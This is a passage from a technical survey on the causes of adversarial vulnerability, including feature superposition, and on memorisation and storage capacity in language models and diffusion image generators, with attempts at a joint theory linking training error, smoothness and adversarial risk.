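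The parity rule has a more complicated boundary, but it isn't harder to learn in the usual statistical sense. Sanyal and colleagues note that the VC dimension of its class, a standard measure of capacity, is one lower than that of straight lines. Their general theorem guarantees only that straight lines have an adversarial risk of at least 0.05%, so it shows that representation can matter, but not that the effect is large.

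One experiment tested whether training on coarse labels makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. It used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes also belong to broader groups. One ResNet-50 learned to predict the groups directly. Another learned the 100 classes, and its scores were summed within each group to predict the group. The second network had a lower adversarial error at every radius tested, perhaps because finer labels forced it to learn features that distinguish the classes within a group. But finer labels also provide more information, which might improve the network in other ways. The second network was still vulnerable, so coarse labels explain at most part of the vulnerability.

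### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so a change in one feature slightly affects the readings of others. If each feature i has a value aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading of feature j is

$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

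On ordinary inputs, most features are zero and the second term, called interference, is usually small. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, and each pair overlaps by 0.2 or −0.2. If the attacker changes every feature by 0.05, choosing the signs so that all the effects on one feature's reading add together, that reading changes by 0.05 × (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 1.04. Without overlap, it would change by 0.05.

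*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When features were zero more often, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable. The correlation between the number of features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 for one kind of attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

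Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which every label is correct by construction. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of K classes, and the label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions before classifying it. If wᵢ is the direction in which it reads class i, the best attack from class a to class b changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

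$$\langle w_i,\ w_b-w_a\rangle$$

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with those of a or b. When m was smaller than K, actual attacks closely matched this formula (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When m equalled K, the class directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

That control doesn't isolate overlap completely, because the network can represent the true rule exactly when m = K but can only approximate it with fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also increased K while keeping m fixed, which lowered accuracy under attack, but increasing K also makes the task harder. In a more specific test of overlap, they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged.

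They then put a narrow layer before the last layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they measured the effect on the eight classes not directly involved and compared it with the effect predicted from overlaps in the last layer. The average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Yet accuracy under attack was low at all widths, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of adversarial examples when that layer is wide enough, though features in earlier layers might still overlap.

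Measuring superposition in earlier layers is difficult because nobody knows the true features. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's outputs as combinations of a few learned directions. Gorton and Lewis found that this reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, which suggests that they had less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) instead counted features by how evenly activity was spread over the learned directions. Adversarial training increased the count up to twofold in tasks with two classes but reduced it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in later ones.

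These results contradict the prediction that robustness always requires fewer features. They don't rule out interference as a cause, because a wide layer may have room for extra features without much more overlap. Both measurements also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links superposition to non-robust features. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack's radius was a tenth of the average input's length. By a rough calculation, that radius is at least five times the typical value of an active weak feature. The attack could therefore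 overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping them had little benefit. The result shows that the explanations based on superposition and non-robust features can fit together, but not that they do in image classifiers.

### How much each cause explains

No experiment has divided the vulnerability of a real image classifier among these causes. Gorton and Lewis say that they can't measure the contribution of superposition because they have no way to change it directly in real networks. The evidence does support some rough limits:

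- An unavoidable trade-off probably explains little at the usual perturbation sizes, if image classes are as well separated as they appear to be.
- Wrong labels add to vulnerability, especially when there are many of them, but explain little of it on standard datasets.
- Overlap between classes in the last layer explains much of the pattern of attacks when that layer is very narrow. Squaring the correlations gives roughly 79% of the variation with two dimensions and 3% with ten. These are shares of an attack's side effects on other classes, not of vulnerability itself.
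- Non-robust features have the strongest evidence in ordinary image classifiers, since networks can learn to classify real pictures from perturbations alone. But the 63.3% accuracy in that experiment measures how informative the perturbations are, not what share of adversarial examples they explain.
- The bias of gradient descent and the choice of representation have clear theoretical examples, but no useful estimate of their size in image classifiers.

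The shares attributed to each cause need not add up to 100%, because several causes can be necessary for the same adversarial example. In the example with 100 clusters, all of the fragility could be attributed to gradient descent, which finds the fragile rule, or to the representation, since one with thresholds would remove it.

Most of these explanations are compatible. The data can contain fragile patterns, training can favour rules that use them, and a crowded representation can make those patterns easier to exploit. The explanations disagree mainly about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it depends on how the feature responds to small input changes. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Testing their claim would require changing how a deep network stores its features while keeping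 the data and the network's accuracy the same.

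## Memorisation and robustness in language models and image generators

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), giving every possible next token a probability. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many continuations of "On Tuesday the minister" are reasonable, but the training text contains only one of them, so in practice the loss on a large collection of text never reaches zero.

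Language models also have far more data per parameter than the CIFAR10 classifiers in the random-label experiment, which had at least 24 parameters per picture. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. With so much text, training may use each document only once.

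### Verbatim recall and counterfactual memorisation

One definition counts a training passage as memorised if a language model, given the beginning and always picking the most probable next token, produces the exact continuation. A looser definition counts any training passage that some input can make the model produce. Morris and colleagues object that output alone doesn't prove memorisation. For example, a model that can add will give the right sum even if that sum was never in its training data.

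Counterfactual memorisation avoids this problem by comparing models trained with and without a document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it from Feldman's label memorisation. They replaced the chance that a model labels an example correctly with the share of a document's tokens that it predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each with about 112 million parameters. Each model made 60 passes through a random quarter of 2.1 million documents.

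Unusual texts scored highest, such as a report in capital letters (0.65). A news story about a specific event scored 0.28, and two nearly identical notices about stock options scored 0.04 each. A text with many copies can be easy to recite and still score low, as with near-copies of a picture. The hardest documents also scored low because even models trained on them predicted them badly, whereas an interpolating classifier fits its hardest examples too.

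As with label memorisation, the average score is roughly training accuracy minus accuracy on new documents. It is between 16 and 17 percentage points for all three collections, though the models made 60 passes over their training data, far more than is usual for large language models.

### How much a language model can store

Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity with random strings, which leave nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The number of bits a model θ has stored about n strings is the amount by which it shortens their description:

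$$704\,n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(x_i)$$

As n grew, this total rose to a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The ceiling averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when the models computed with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings.

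In results from 2026, capacity also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but most of the estimates are lower. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured capacity with random 100-bit strings, some far more frequent than others. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random answers to short equations. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of a small set of weights added to a trained model.

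| Source | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | 0.79 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | At least 2.0 on one model |

Differences in the amount of training probably explain part of the spread. Morris and colleagues presented about 2 billion strings to each model, 40 times as many as Nguyen and colleagues presented to their 12-layer models. In earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but 1 bit per parameter after 100.

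Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters. They found that the width a one-layer transformer needed to learn N random facts perfectly grew only with log N, for N between 45 and 49,920. The number of parameters therefore grows like (log N)². However, this count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and grows with the dataset. At fixed precision, (log N)² numbers can't hold N independent facts once N is large, so the table must hold most of the information. The result is compatible with capacity being at most linear in the total number of parameters.

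Larger models also memorise in fewer presentations. Nguyen and colleagues found that practice at memorising is part of the reason. When they replaced all the strings with new random ones halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, then learned some strings from a single presentation. The attention layers had learned a reusable way to tell strings apart, while later layers stored the strings. This may be relevant to Attri and Guth's finding that image classifiers need fewer passes to fit random labels when the training set is larger. Because models can learn some strings from a single presentation, using each document only once doesn't rule out memorisation.

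### When the data exceed the capacity

The two kinds of model differ in how much capacity they have relative to their training data. The labels of CIFAR10 contain at most 50,000 × log₂10, or 166,000 bits. If the small Inception network could store 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 36 times that. At the same rate, the language model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of its training tokens. The model can memorise some passages completely, but not most of them.

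Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on real web text with duplicates removed. The models memorised training sets small enough to fit within their capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, the models stored less about individual passages and their loss on new text fell. This loss was highest near the point where the amount of data equalled the capacity, like the peak at p = n in linear regression. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

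With enough training data, the models completed training passages no more often than new ones, so their successes came from generalisation. This result applies to average passages in text without duplicates, and models may still memorise a passage that appears many times on the web.

A full memory isn't always necessary for generalisation. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where a rule gives every answer. Some models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set still learned the rule without memorising first. Song and Ye explain this by speed. The number of passes needed to memorise random answers was about

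$$12\,e^{11.1 f}$$

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. This is 37 passes at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. If the model can find the rule sooner than that, it generalises immediately. A larger model memorises faster, so it tends to fit the training answers first and learn the rule later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which the two times crossed correlated with the size at which grokking began, though it didn't match exactly.

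### Why image generators generalise before they copy

Speed matters even more in diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator. Training adds random noise to pictures and teaches a network to remove it. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

If the noise has standard deviation s in each pixel value, the best possible reconstruction of a noisy picture z, judged only on the n training pictures, is

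$$\hat x(z) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\lVert z - x_i\rVert^2/2s^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert z - x_i\rVert^2/2s^2}}$$

This is a weighted average of training pictures, similar to the averages of nearby labels in the theory of benign overfitting. When s is small, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training picture, so a generator that minimises its training loss outputs copies of its training pictures. Its training loss still isn't zero, because different pictures can produce the same noisy picture.

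Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, conclude that diffusion models, unlike classifiers, cannot both fully memorise their training data and generalise. For a generator, generalisation means producing images that are both new and faithful to the data distribution. It is unclear why networks large enough to copy their training set usually generate new images instead.

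In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that models start generating good images much earlier in training than they start copying their training images. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

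Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training pictures. That is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 10 million for 32,768. With fewer than about 330 pictures, copying would begin before quality levelled off.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that the onset of copying was proportional to n, the size of the training set, even when they used the whole set at every training step. Each picture then came up equally often whatever the value of n, so copying does not start later with larger datasets merely because each picture comes up less often.

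They explain the delay with a random-features model trained on Gaussian data. Gradient descent learns along separate directions, and the time needed for each is proportional to (p/d)/λ, where λ measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the directions that affect the loss fall into two groups:

- In a few directions, λ is of order p/d. They reflect the distribution as a whole, and the network learns them in a time that doesn't depend on n.
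- In the others, λ is of order p/n. They reflect the particular training examples, and the network learns them in a time of order n/d.

Stopping training between the two stages gives a model that generalises, even though it has enough parameters to memorise. If n exceeds a threshold that depends on the network, the network can no longer represent the copying solution. The face experiments covered only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, and within that range larger networks reached both stages sooner.

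Marion and Wu found the same effect of dataset size on CIFAR-10, with networks of up to 201 million parameters. They think early stopping, combined with this linear delay, mostly explains why large models avoid copying their training data. Other proposed causes include learning rates too high for training to settle on a solution that copies the data, and architectures that favour smooth or local patterns. The delay does not prevent all copying, since Bonnaire and colleagues cite evidence that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduce some of their training images.

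The familiar gap between training and test performance does not detect memorisation in generators. Marion and Wu used standard measures of distance between distributions to compare generated pictures with the training set and with the test set. The two distances stayed almost equal even after the model had started copying training pictures, because the two sets have such similar distributions. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) instead measures how much a generated picture reveals about which model or training set produced it, which is closer to membership information.

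### Facts as part of the task

Copying is a failure for an image generator, but a language model has to store many things exactly. No rule predicts the capital of a country or the date of a treaty. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, also list legal clauses and dosage instructions. Feldman's argument about rare examples applies strongly here, since a fact may appear in few documents and users may ask about it directly.

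Zhang and Emami varied the pressure to memorise while keeping the architecture, data and number of training steps fixed. They mixed the usual loss with a sharpened version that pushes the model towards near-certain predictions of the training text. At full strength, a small GPT-2 model's loss on selected training questions fell from 2.41 to 1.74, while its loss on new questions barely changed (2.58 and 2.56). A moderate setting raised the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 32.4% to 41.7%. They attribute this gain mainly to better recall of facts.

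A stored fact can also support new inferences. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on a graph with many separate paths of equal length leading out from one root. The models memorised which nodes were neighbours and also learned, for 75% of the paths, to name the first node after the root when given the last node.

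On the remaining paths, the models had trained only on pairs of neighbours. They still named the first node with accuracy of up to 100%, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The usual picture of memory as a lookup table makes this hard to explain. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the two ways of scoring whether v belongs with u are

$$\text{lookup: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

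In the lookup version, the vectors are arbitrary and the matrix W lists the neighbouring pairs. Getting from one end of a path to the other takes up to ten lookups in a row, which is very hard to learn without help at each step. In the geometric version, nodes on the same path have similar vectors, so a single comparison finds the answer. The trained models had vectors of this kind, even when trained only on neighbouring pairs.

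It isn't clear why the networks learned a geometry instead of a lookup table. On small graphs, gradient descent could find a lookup table in two steps, while the geometry took about 100 steps, and the networks had enough capacity for either. The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that geometric storage may be less exact and may lead to false associations. But it shows that memorising arbitrary pairs and inferring something new from them can be the same process.

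### Robustness without a radius

For pictures, a small radius ρ usually guarantees that the true label stays the same. Text has no such distance. Adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. A definition of adversarial risk for text therefore needs a set B(x) of changes that keep the right answer:

$$R_B(f) = \Pr_x\big[\,\text{there is a } z \in B(x) \text{ with } f(z) \ne f^*(x)\,\big]$$

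Results for one choice of this set may not hold for another. If a question has many good answers, f\* must also become a set of acceptable outputs.

Some tests of "robustness" use changes that destroy the input's meaning, so a high score isn't clearly good. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked eight language models whether the second sentence followed from the first. On the MNLI benchmark, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool earlier models, they kept only 14% to 29%. The one model that reasoned before answering kept about the same share on both.

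The evidence suggests that memorisation of MNLI does not explain the difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public pretraining dataset for the benchmarks' texts and compared items whose first sentence appeared there with the other items. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. The models also kept more accuracy on newly written items in MNLI's style than on new items without its verbal cues. Words such as "not" often indicate the answer in MNLI, and they remain when the nouns are removed. The models were relying on patterns that predict the label, much as image classifiers rely on non-robust features.

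### Whether memorisation makes models easier to mislead

The most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared the versions after 3 and 10 passes through the data. The 10-pass version assigned much lower probabilities to the reference solutions to new problems, but solved just as many. They then added harmless opening phrases to the prompts, such as a promise to work through the problem together.

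| Test | Accuracy after 3 passes (%) | Accuracy after 10 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, ordinary prompts | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Same problems, average over four added phrases | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| Six other mathematics benchmarks, average | 60.2 | 58.1 |

The added phrases lowered the earlier version's score by 1.5 points and the later version's by 4.0. This resembles benign overfitting in regression, where fitting noise does little harm on ordinary inputs but more harm under adversarial attack. However, the difference is small, and seven more training passes change other things besides memorisation.

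Zhang and Emami's method avoids that confound, but their robustness test was uninformative, and they call its result inconclusive. They measured accuracy on altered inputs in a task with four possible answers, and all their models scored between 28% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Other experiments test whether recall of memorised text is fragile. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reports that changes to the input disrupt recall of text with little redundancy more than recall of repetitive text. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), the internal representations of memorised passages recovered less well from added noise than those of other passages. A model's recall of a memorised passage may therefore be easy to disrupt, but this doesn't make the model more likely to be wrong about anything else.

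None of these experiments searched for the worst change within a defined set, as attacks on image classifiers do. No experiment appears to have varied memorisation alone in a capable language model and then measured the model's adversarial risk.

Memorisation creates a different weakness, which is that chosen inputs can make a model reproduce its training text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered phone numbers and usernames this way. The output is a correct copy, so it doesn't count as an error under adversarial risk.

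### Which results for classifiers carry over

The idea of label memorisation applies almost unchanged to language models and image generators, and the case for memorising rare examples is probably stronger for language models than for classifiers. The theory of benign overfitting applies less well, because a diffusion model that fits its training data exactly copies that data, though the theory is still a useful comparison for repeated fine-tuning.

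The theorems that link wrong labels to adversarial examples don't apply directly to text, because they require a distance that determines which inputs an error affects. A false statement in the training data is the nearest equivalent of a wrong label, but no radius determines which questions it will lead the model to answer wrongly. The law of robustness concerns models that fit their data below the noise level. A language model with the capacity to store only 0.002 bits per training token can't do that on average, although it can for the few passages it memorises.

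## What a theory of all three would have to explain

The law of robustness relates a model's training error to its Lipschitz constant L, which measures worst-case smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with MNIST experiments that measured a third quantity, error on adversarially perturbed test images. They assumed that low error on these images implies low training error and a small L, and called the interplay of the three quantities a "fantastic open problem".

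An example shows that no two of these quantities determine the third. Suppose each input's true label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input's first coordinate equals this label, and its other 3,072 coordinates form a random point on a sphere of radius 1. There are 50,000 training examples, 10% of which have flipped labels, and an attacker can move an input by up to ρ = 0.5. Each classifier predicts the sign of a score, with zero counting as positive. The inputs are almost certainly all more than 1.3 apart, so a score can have a small bump around each training example without affecting predictions on new inputs.

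| Score | Training error | L | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule (four times the first coordinate, capped at ±1) | 10% | 4 | 0 |
| True rule, with a bump at each mislabelled example | 0 | 4 | About 0 |
| Bumps at all training examples, zero elsewhere | 0 | 4 | About 50% |
| True rule with bumps, plus a sharp spike at the origin | 0 | About 1,000 | About 0 |

Adding bumps to the true rule removes the training error without changing L or, in practice, the risk. Keeping only the bumps leaves the training error and L unchanged, but the classifier no longer makes useful predictions on new inputs. The spike multiplies L by about 250 but doesn't change the risk, because every input is 1.4 away from the origin, which no attacker can reach.

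What decides between these classifiers is the training method, so it has to be part of the problem. For a data distribution, a noise rate η, a number of examples n, an architecture with p parameters, a training procedure A and a radius ρ, the task is to find the joint distribution of

$$\big(\text{training error of } f,\ \ L(f),\ \ R_\rho(f)\big), \qquad f \sim A(S)$$

where S is the random training set and R_ρ is the adversarial risk. Ordinary test error is the case ρ = 0. A complete theory would also predict which examples the model memorises, since the training error alone doesn't distinguish a stored penguin from a typical dog.

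### What the theory has to reproduce

Any joint theory has to account for at least these findings:

- Networks can fit random labels, yet they generalise when the labels are true.
- Fitting wrong labels costs almost no accuracy in some settings and a lot in others.
- Memorising rare, correctly labelled examples improves accuracy on similar new ones.
- As label noise increases, adversarial risk rises much faster than test error.
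- Networks are vulnerable even when nearly all their training labels are right.
- Long adversarial training raises adversarial risk, while long ordinary training rarely raises test error much.
- Larger networks tend to be more robust after adversarial training, but size alone does not make a network robust.

Prediction is a better test of a theory than explaining known results, which is easy with enough adjustable constants. With 10% random labels on CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 had an adversarial error of about 80% at a radius of 1/255. A good theory would predict that figure from the noise rate, the sample size and the architecture before anyone trained the network. It would also predict the effect of halving the noise, doubling the number of training images or replacing the random errors with human ones. The existing theorems about all interpolating classifiers can't do this, because they need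 far more examples than any dataset contains.

### Smoothness and the robust generalisation gap

*Does Order Matter* takes up Bubeck and Sellke's problem directly. Its main lemma concerns the gap between a model's loss on attacked new examples and its loss on attacked training examples. Let T be the mean squared training error and σ² the noise level. Moving a training input by up to ρ changes the prediction by at most Lρ, so the loss on attacked training examples is at most (√T + Lρ)². On new examples the label noise alone makes the loss at least σ². Therefore

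$$\text{robust gap} \ \ge\ \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{T} + L\rho\big)^2$$

For labels of ±1 with η = 0.1, σ² is 0.36. If L = 4 and ρ = 0.05, a model that fits its training labels exactly has a gap of at least 0.32. This lower bound falls to zero when Lρ reaches 0.6.

This gap counts errors against the recorded labels, and no model can predict which new labels will be wrong, so the gap differs from the adversarial risk. For example, the true rule with bumps has such a gap at small ρ, although its adversarial risk is about zero. A smaller L guarantees a larger gap, because a smoother function does better on attacked training examples. The lemma can therefore show that a model has fitted noise, but not that it is fragile.

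The gap implies a lower bound on L because a large gap requires a function class with high enough Rademacher complexity. For smooth functions in d dimensions, this complexity shrinks roughly as Ln^(−1/d), so L must be at least of order n^(1/d). Wu and colleagues had already proved this bound without an attacker. The attack doesn't change the order because the worst squared error near an input occurs at the largest or smallest nearby value of f. Both values are functions of the input with Lipschitz constants of at most L, so the attack only doubles the bound on complexity.

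*Does Order Matter* then looks at a local scale, meaning only functions whose robust loss on new data has a mean square of at most r. If the training error is ε below σ² and the inputs lie in a region of diameter D, the bound up to constants is

$$L \ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon} + D\,n^{-1/d} + \rho\sqrt{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \varepsilon - n^{-1/d} - \sqrt{r/n}$$

when Δ is positive. For fixed ρ > 0, this bound levels off as n grows, at a value proportional to 1/ρ. The paper's explanation is that the full class contains so many functions that a perturbation makes no difference to the order, whereas it does among the functions that training might actually reach.

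That reading seems too strong. A function that satisfies the condition on r for some positive ρ also satisfies it for ρ = 0, where the formula gives a larger lower bound on L, so the n^(1/d) bound still applies to it. The order changes because the argument gets weaker as ρ grows, not because the attack allows a smoother fit.

The bound is also of little use for images. With the constants set to 1, n = 50,000, η = 0.1 and an exact fit, Δ is positive only if d is at most about 10. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters. *Does Order Matter* has no experiments, and its proposed next steps are to test the √(r/n) term and extend the work to classification losses.

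### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) takes a different approach, starting with a model simple enough to solve completely. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of ⟨w\*, x⟩ for a hidden vector w\*. The remaining examples are "facts", whose labels are random, with either sign equally likely. Half of the facts agree with the rule by chance, so if a fraction η of all labels disagree with the rule, facts make up a fraction 2η of the data.

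The training data look like data with ordinary label noise, but the learner is scored on returning the recorded label of every fact as well as on applying the rule to new inputs. A linear classifier can't do both when n is large compared with d. Even with weights exactly equal to w\*, it would get half of the facts wrong.

Kernel ridge regression has more room. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities K(u) between the new input and each training input, where u is their overlap, scaled so that an input has an overlap of about 1 with itself. Two different inputs overlap by only about 1/√d. In high dimension, just two features of the kernel then matter:

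$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

The quantity μ₁² is the response to small overlaps, through which many examples together determine the rule. The quantity μ⋆² is extra similarity that an input has only with itself, so the model can use it to store a label with little effect on new predictions. The 100,000 weak coordinates did the same job in the linear example of benign overfitting, and they also acted as a penalty on the useful weight. The same happens here. With an explicit ridge penalty λ, the error on new inputs is lowest when

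$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-2\eta)^2} - 1\right)$$

A kernel that satisfies this with λ close to zero recalls every fact and predicts new cases as well as kernel ridge regression can. If μ⋆² is smaller, the best predictions need a larger λ, and the model fails to recall some facts. If μ⋆² is too large, the kernel recalls the facts but learns the rule less well.

For η = 0.05, the ideal ratio of μ⋆² to μ₁² is 0.94. The kernel of an infinitely wide random-features model has a ratio of 0.36 with ReLU activation and 0.09 with the smooth function erf. This fits the calculations of Farné and colleagues, in which ReLU could both recall and predict well but erf could not. With about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel ridge regression has an error of 20.8% on new inputs, compared with 20.1% for an ideal learner that knows how the data arose but not w\* or which labels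 are facts.

The ideal learner's relative advantage grows with more data. The error of kernel ridge regression falls in proportion to √(d/n) for every kernel, while the ideal learner's falls in proportion to d/n. A hundred times as much data cuts the kernel method's error by a factor of 10 and the ideal learner's by a factor of 100. Farné and colleagues ask whether any neural network can match the faster rate and still recall the facts. The ideal learner with a lookup table for its training set would do both, so the difficulty is finding such a solution by training.

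They also tested real pictures from CIFAR10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were the random labels given to 1,228 pictures of cars in a training set of 6,144. They froze each network's features and refitted its last layer with different penalties. With random features, the penalty that worked best for telling cats from dogs made the model forget the labels of a substantial share of the cars. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the model that was best at telling cats from dogs still recalled every car's label. Learned features can remove the trade-off, though this may have been an easy case because all the facts came from a class that looks nothing like a cat or a dog. Random labels scattered among the cats and dogs might be harder to store separately.

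For Farné and colleagues, the main thing left to explain is how training builds such features. A joint theory would also have to fill two other gaps in their model. The model's facts are random, so storing one never helps with a new case, whereas storing a penguin does. The model also leaves out adversarial risk, and its data would be a poor test of that risk because the rule's boundary passes within 0.67 of half of all inputs, although a typical input has length √d.

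### An attack built from one training example

Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of matter from that of its many particles, has also produced a formula for robustness. Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, studies dense Hopfield networks, which are models of memory that assign an energy to each pattern of d values, each +1 or −1. The network changes a corrupted pattern step by step, lowering its energy until it settles, ideally at a stored pattern.

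In this setting, a teacher network generates n noisy examples from a single hidden pattern, which a student network has to recover. Each example has almost no overlap with the pattern, but together they indicate what it is. In the case Thériault simulates, the student's energy falls as the sum of the fourth powers of its overlaps with the examples rises.

The attacker starts the student at the hidden pattern, but with a share s of the values copied from one training example. Two forces then compete:

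- All the examples together pull the student towards the hidden pattern, with a strength proportional to c(1 − s)³.
- The copied example pulls the student towards itself, with a strength proportional to s³.

Here c grows in proportion to the number of examples and equals 6n/d² at the noise level of the simulations. The student recovers the hidden pattern as long as

$$s < \frac{c^{1/3}}{1 + c^{1/3}}$$

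With c = 1, the attacker has to copy half of the values to succeed, and this rises to two thirds with eight times as much data. Simulations with d = 1,024 agreed well with the formula. Using random values instead of copied ones does almost no harm.

In the earlier example on a line, more data of the same quality made more inputs vulnerable, because the classifier had to fit every wrong label. Here more data helps, because the student doesn't have to fit any particular example and the others can outweigh it. A joint theory would have to specify which of these situations a trained network is in.

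The same reasoning explains why dense Hopfield networks resist attacks when they store whole prototypes rather than separate features, as Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield observed. If the examples lie close to the hidden pattern, an attacker who pulls the student to one of them does little harm.

Thériault suggests that the formula may explain why larger networks are often more robust. But c depends on the number of examples, and the argument extends to network size only by an analogy that treats the examples as weights. Copying half of the values is also a clearly visible change. Thériault cautions that the teacher has only one pattern, so the student has no second class to confuse it with. A fuller account of misclassification would need a teacher with at least two patterns.

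### Membership information under attack

Information-theoretic bounds can cover robustness with a small change. The bound based on conditional mutual information (CMI), which measures how much the weights reveal about who was in the training set, holds for any loss between 0 and 1. One such loss is 1 if the attacker can cause an error within radius ρ and 0 otherwise. This gives

$$\text{expected robust gap} \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}$$

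The inequality also gives a minimum amount of memorisation for a given generalisation gap. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a gap between training and test accuracy of 53 percentage points under adversarial attack and 13 points without an attack. If these gaps are typical of the training method, the network's weights contain at least 0.2 bits of information per training example on average. The second gap alone would imply a minimum of about 0.01 bits. This fits the finding that adversarial training makes membership attacks more successful.

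Low CMI guarantees neither accuracy nor robustness, though, because a network that ignores its training data has a CMI of zero and is useless.

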